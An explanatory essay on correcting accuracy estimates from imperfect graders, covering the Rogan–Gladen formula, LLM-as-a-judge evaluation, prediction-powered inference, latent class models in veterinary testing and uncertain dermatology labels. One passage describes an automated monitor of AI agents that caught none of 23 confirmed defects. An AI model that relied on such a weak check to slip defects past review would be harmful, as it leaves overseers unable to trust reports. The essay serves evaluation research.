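Medical statisticians have long had to estimate how common a disease is from tests that make mistakes. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. If π is the true share of positive cases, a test or authority will label positive the share

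p = πs + (1 − π)(1 − c)

The first part is its correct positives and the second its false ones. Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

π = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the worked example, the authority labels 270 truly positive cases and 35 truly negative cases as positive, so p, the share labelled positive, is 0.305. The correction gives 0.255 / 0.85 = 0.30, the true share of positive cases. It doesn't show which 30 positive cases the authority missed.

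A developer who knows the authority's error rates can correct a classifier's score in a similar way. A labels 320 cases positive, and the authority also labels 258.25 of those positive. Let x be the number of true positives among A's 320. If A's errors are independent of the authority's, then 0.90x + 0.05(320 − x) = 258.25, so x = 285. A therefore found 285 of the 300 positive cases, a sensitivity of 0.95.

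The same calculation for B gives a sensitivity of about 111%, which is impossible. The calculation fails because B repeats the authority's mistakes, so their errors aren't independent. The developer can at least tell from this result that something is wrong, but a smaller overlap might go unnoticed. If A shared 10 of its 50 mistakes with the authority, in proportion across positive and negative cases, the calculation would put A's accuracy at 96.6%, which is believable but false.

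Researchers now apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to scores from language models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. This grader will pass 60% of a model's answers if half are correct, and 84% if 90% are correct. The raw score is therefore too high for weak models and too low for strong ones, and the correction removes both biases.

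The error rates usually come from a sample that people have labelled. For one set of values, Lee and colleagues estimate that a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 human-labelled examples, even with unlimited machine grades.

Those error rates must also hold for the new cases. The correction still works if the new cases contain a different share of positives, but not if they are harder to judge. Performance can change greatly between datasets. Högberg and colleagues cite work in which undocumented processing had made a set of MRI scans artificially easy, and performance dropped by 47% on newly collected scans.

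*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s + c − 1 is small, meaning the grader is barely better than chance. With the authority's rates, s + c − 1 is 0.85, so a one-point error in p moves the estimate by about 1.2 points. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.55, it would be 0.10, and the same error would move the estimate by 10 points.

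The correction also fails if the grader finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check on AI agents that handle customers' transactions. In one batch, the check found no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. With p = 0, the formula gives zero or less. The check's estimated sensitivity was about 0.2. If each defect had an independent 20% chance of being caught, the check would miss all 23 only about once in 170 batches. The estimate counted kinds of defect, not individual defects, and apparently didn't apply to this batch.

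Prediction-powered inference avoids dividing by a small number. In its simplest form, it takes the share of positives that people found in a labelled sample and adds the machine's share on the new cases minus its share on that sample. If people found 30% positive in the sample, and the machine found 32% there and 36% in the new cases, the estimate is 34%. A refined version multiplies this difference, 4 points in the example, by a factor chosen to reduce random error.

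Both methods assume there is a fact separate from the verdict they correct. If the ruling itself determines whether a case is positive, sensitivity and specificity are both 1 by definition, and the Rogan–Gladen formula returns p unchanged.

Lee and colleagues "treat human evaluation as the ground truth" and assume that a fixed procedure settles any disagreement, so the fact they presuppose is what people would say. Their corrected score is an excellent estimate of how often people would approve of a model's answers, but a poor estimate of how often the answers are true if people often approve of false ones.

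### Estimating errors without an answer key

Sometimes nobody knows the authority's error rates, because there are no reliable labels to compare its verdicts with. The statisticians Hui and Walter showed that the results of two imperfect tests can be enough to estimate the error rates of both. Methods like theirs are called latent class models because they treat the true label as an unobserved variable.

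Veterinary researchers use these models often. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the probability that two tests are both positive as

πs₁s₂ + (1 − π)(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)

Similar formulas give the chance that both are negative, or that only one of them is positive. The researcher counts how often each combination occurs and looks for the values of π, s and c that best fit the counts.

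One population isn't enough for two tests. There are five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of positives, π), but the four counts give only three independent numbers because their total is known. A second population with a different share of positives gives three more numbers and adds only one unknown, making six of each. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives the general condition that R tests need at least R / (2^(R−1) − 1) populations, so one population is enough for three tests.

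A developer could in principle treat classifier A and the authority as two tests and compare two regions, one with 30% positive cases and one with 10%. She would have to make three assumptions:

- The two regions really do have different shares of positive cases.
- Each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both.
- The tests' errors are independent given the true label.

*Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains the independence assumption, which is that once you know an animal's true status, one test's result shouldn't change what you expect from the other.

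Age disputes would break at least two of these assumptions. The software's error rates differ between groups with different origins, and it may misclassify the same people as the social workers do. A latent class model might then count anyone who looks adult to both as truly adult.

According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, ignoring dependence between tests' errors can bias estimates of both accuracy and prevalence. Errors can overlap because two tests measure the same substance, or because every test does better on severe cases. The second cause seems hard to avoid in law and medicine, where a borderline case is difficult for everyone.

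Researchers can add terms for the overlap if they know where to expect it. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of sheep and goats, allowed for overlap between two antibody tests that measure the same biological process, and between two other tests that some earlier studies had treated as independent. Such choices affect the results, and *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* calls this dependence on the chosen model the key caveat of the approach.

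The calculation doesn't identify which hidden group is the positive one. Swapping the groups and reading every test result as its opposite fits the counts equally well, so the researcher has to assume that the tests are better than chance. That assumption is safe enough for a blood test, but the name of the hidden group then comes from the researcher rather than the data.

Latent class models can't show that there is a fact to find, either. If two friends rate the ice cream at two shops, a model may well produce a sensitivity and a specificity for each friend, although on Coleman and Leiter's scale neither can be mistaken about what tastes good to them. With cattle, there is an independent reason to believe the hidden group exists, since a cow has either had the virus or not. With penumbral legal cases, Hart would say that the model has found only a shared tendency among judges.

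### Uncertain labels in dermatology

If several experts have labelled each case, a developer can account for their disagreement when scoring a classifier instead of settling it first. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) does this for software that chooses among 419 skin conditions from photographs. Several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they thought possible in each case.

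The usual method gives a condition one point for each first-place ranking, half a point for each second and a third of a point for each third, then treats the condition with the highest total as correct. Stutz and colleagues instead used the rankings to generate many plausible sets of probabilities for the conditions, then calculated how often the classifier's answer included the most probable condition. The result depends on how much they trust the dermatologists. They had no sure way to measure how much trust was justified, so they repeated the calculation for different levels of trust.

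In one difficult case, the leading candidates were haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. One classifier left melanoma out of its three suggestions. Its list contained the top condition in 70% of the simulations under one statistical model and 52% under another. A classifier that listed both conditions scored 100% and 99%. Scoring against haemangioma alone would have made the two classifiers look equally good.

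The top condition was seriously uncertain for at least a quarter of the photographs. The usual scoring typically overestimated the classifiers' performance. At one fixed level of trust, accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points between the best and worst simulations. The ranking of the classifiers also changed when Stutz and colleagues scored them on identifying the right set of two or three conditions instead of only the top one.

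They distinguish uncertainty that comes from the labellers from uncertainty that comes from the photograph. More or better dermatologists can reduce the first kind, but they can't recover what the camera didn't record. Even then, the patient may have a definite condition that a biopsy would reveal. The adjusted score more accurately reflects what dermatologists can tell from pictures, but assigning 60% to melanoma doesn't make that diagnosis partly true.

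### More than one reasonable answer

A rating can also be unsettled when someone asked whether a comment is "toxic" understands it perfectly but thinks yes and no are both reasonable answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced-choice questions, which make the rater pick one answer, with response-set questions, which let her select every answer she finds reasonable.

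Forcing raters to choose one label can change the majority label without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose 30% of raters think only "toxic" is reasonable, 30% think only "not toxic" is, and 40% would accept either. "Toxic" loses with 40% of the answers if a quarter of that last group choose it, but wins with 60% if three-quarters do. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish this effect from careless mistakes and from real differences in how people understand the question.

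The effect can also make the worse of two graders look better. Suppose 60 out of 100 comments have one reasonable label and 40 could reasonably be labeled either way, and raters forced to choose always call those 40 "not toxic". One grader labels 50 of the 60 clear comments correctly and calls all 40 others "not toxic", so it agrees with the raters 90% of the time. The other grader gets all 60 right but calls the 40 "toxic", so it agrees 60% of the time. If any reasonable answer counts as correct, the first grader scores 90% and the second scores 100%.

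The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. In the worst case, the grader chosen by forced-choice agreement performed 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. The wording of the question can therefore determine which system a developer buys.

Response sets suit tumour boards well, since surgery and radiotherapy may both be acceptable for the same patient. They are a poor fit for age disputes because only one label can be true, even if a social worker's evidence makes both "under 18" and "18 or over" reasonable. If the developer accepted either answer as correct, the hardest cases would no longer test the software, since it would get credit even when its answer was wrong.
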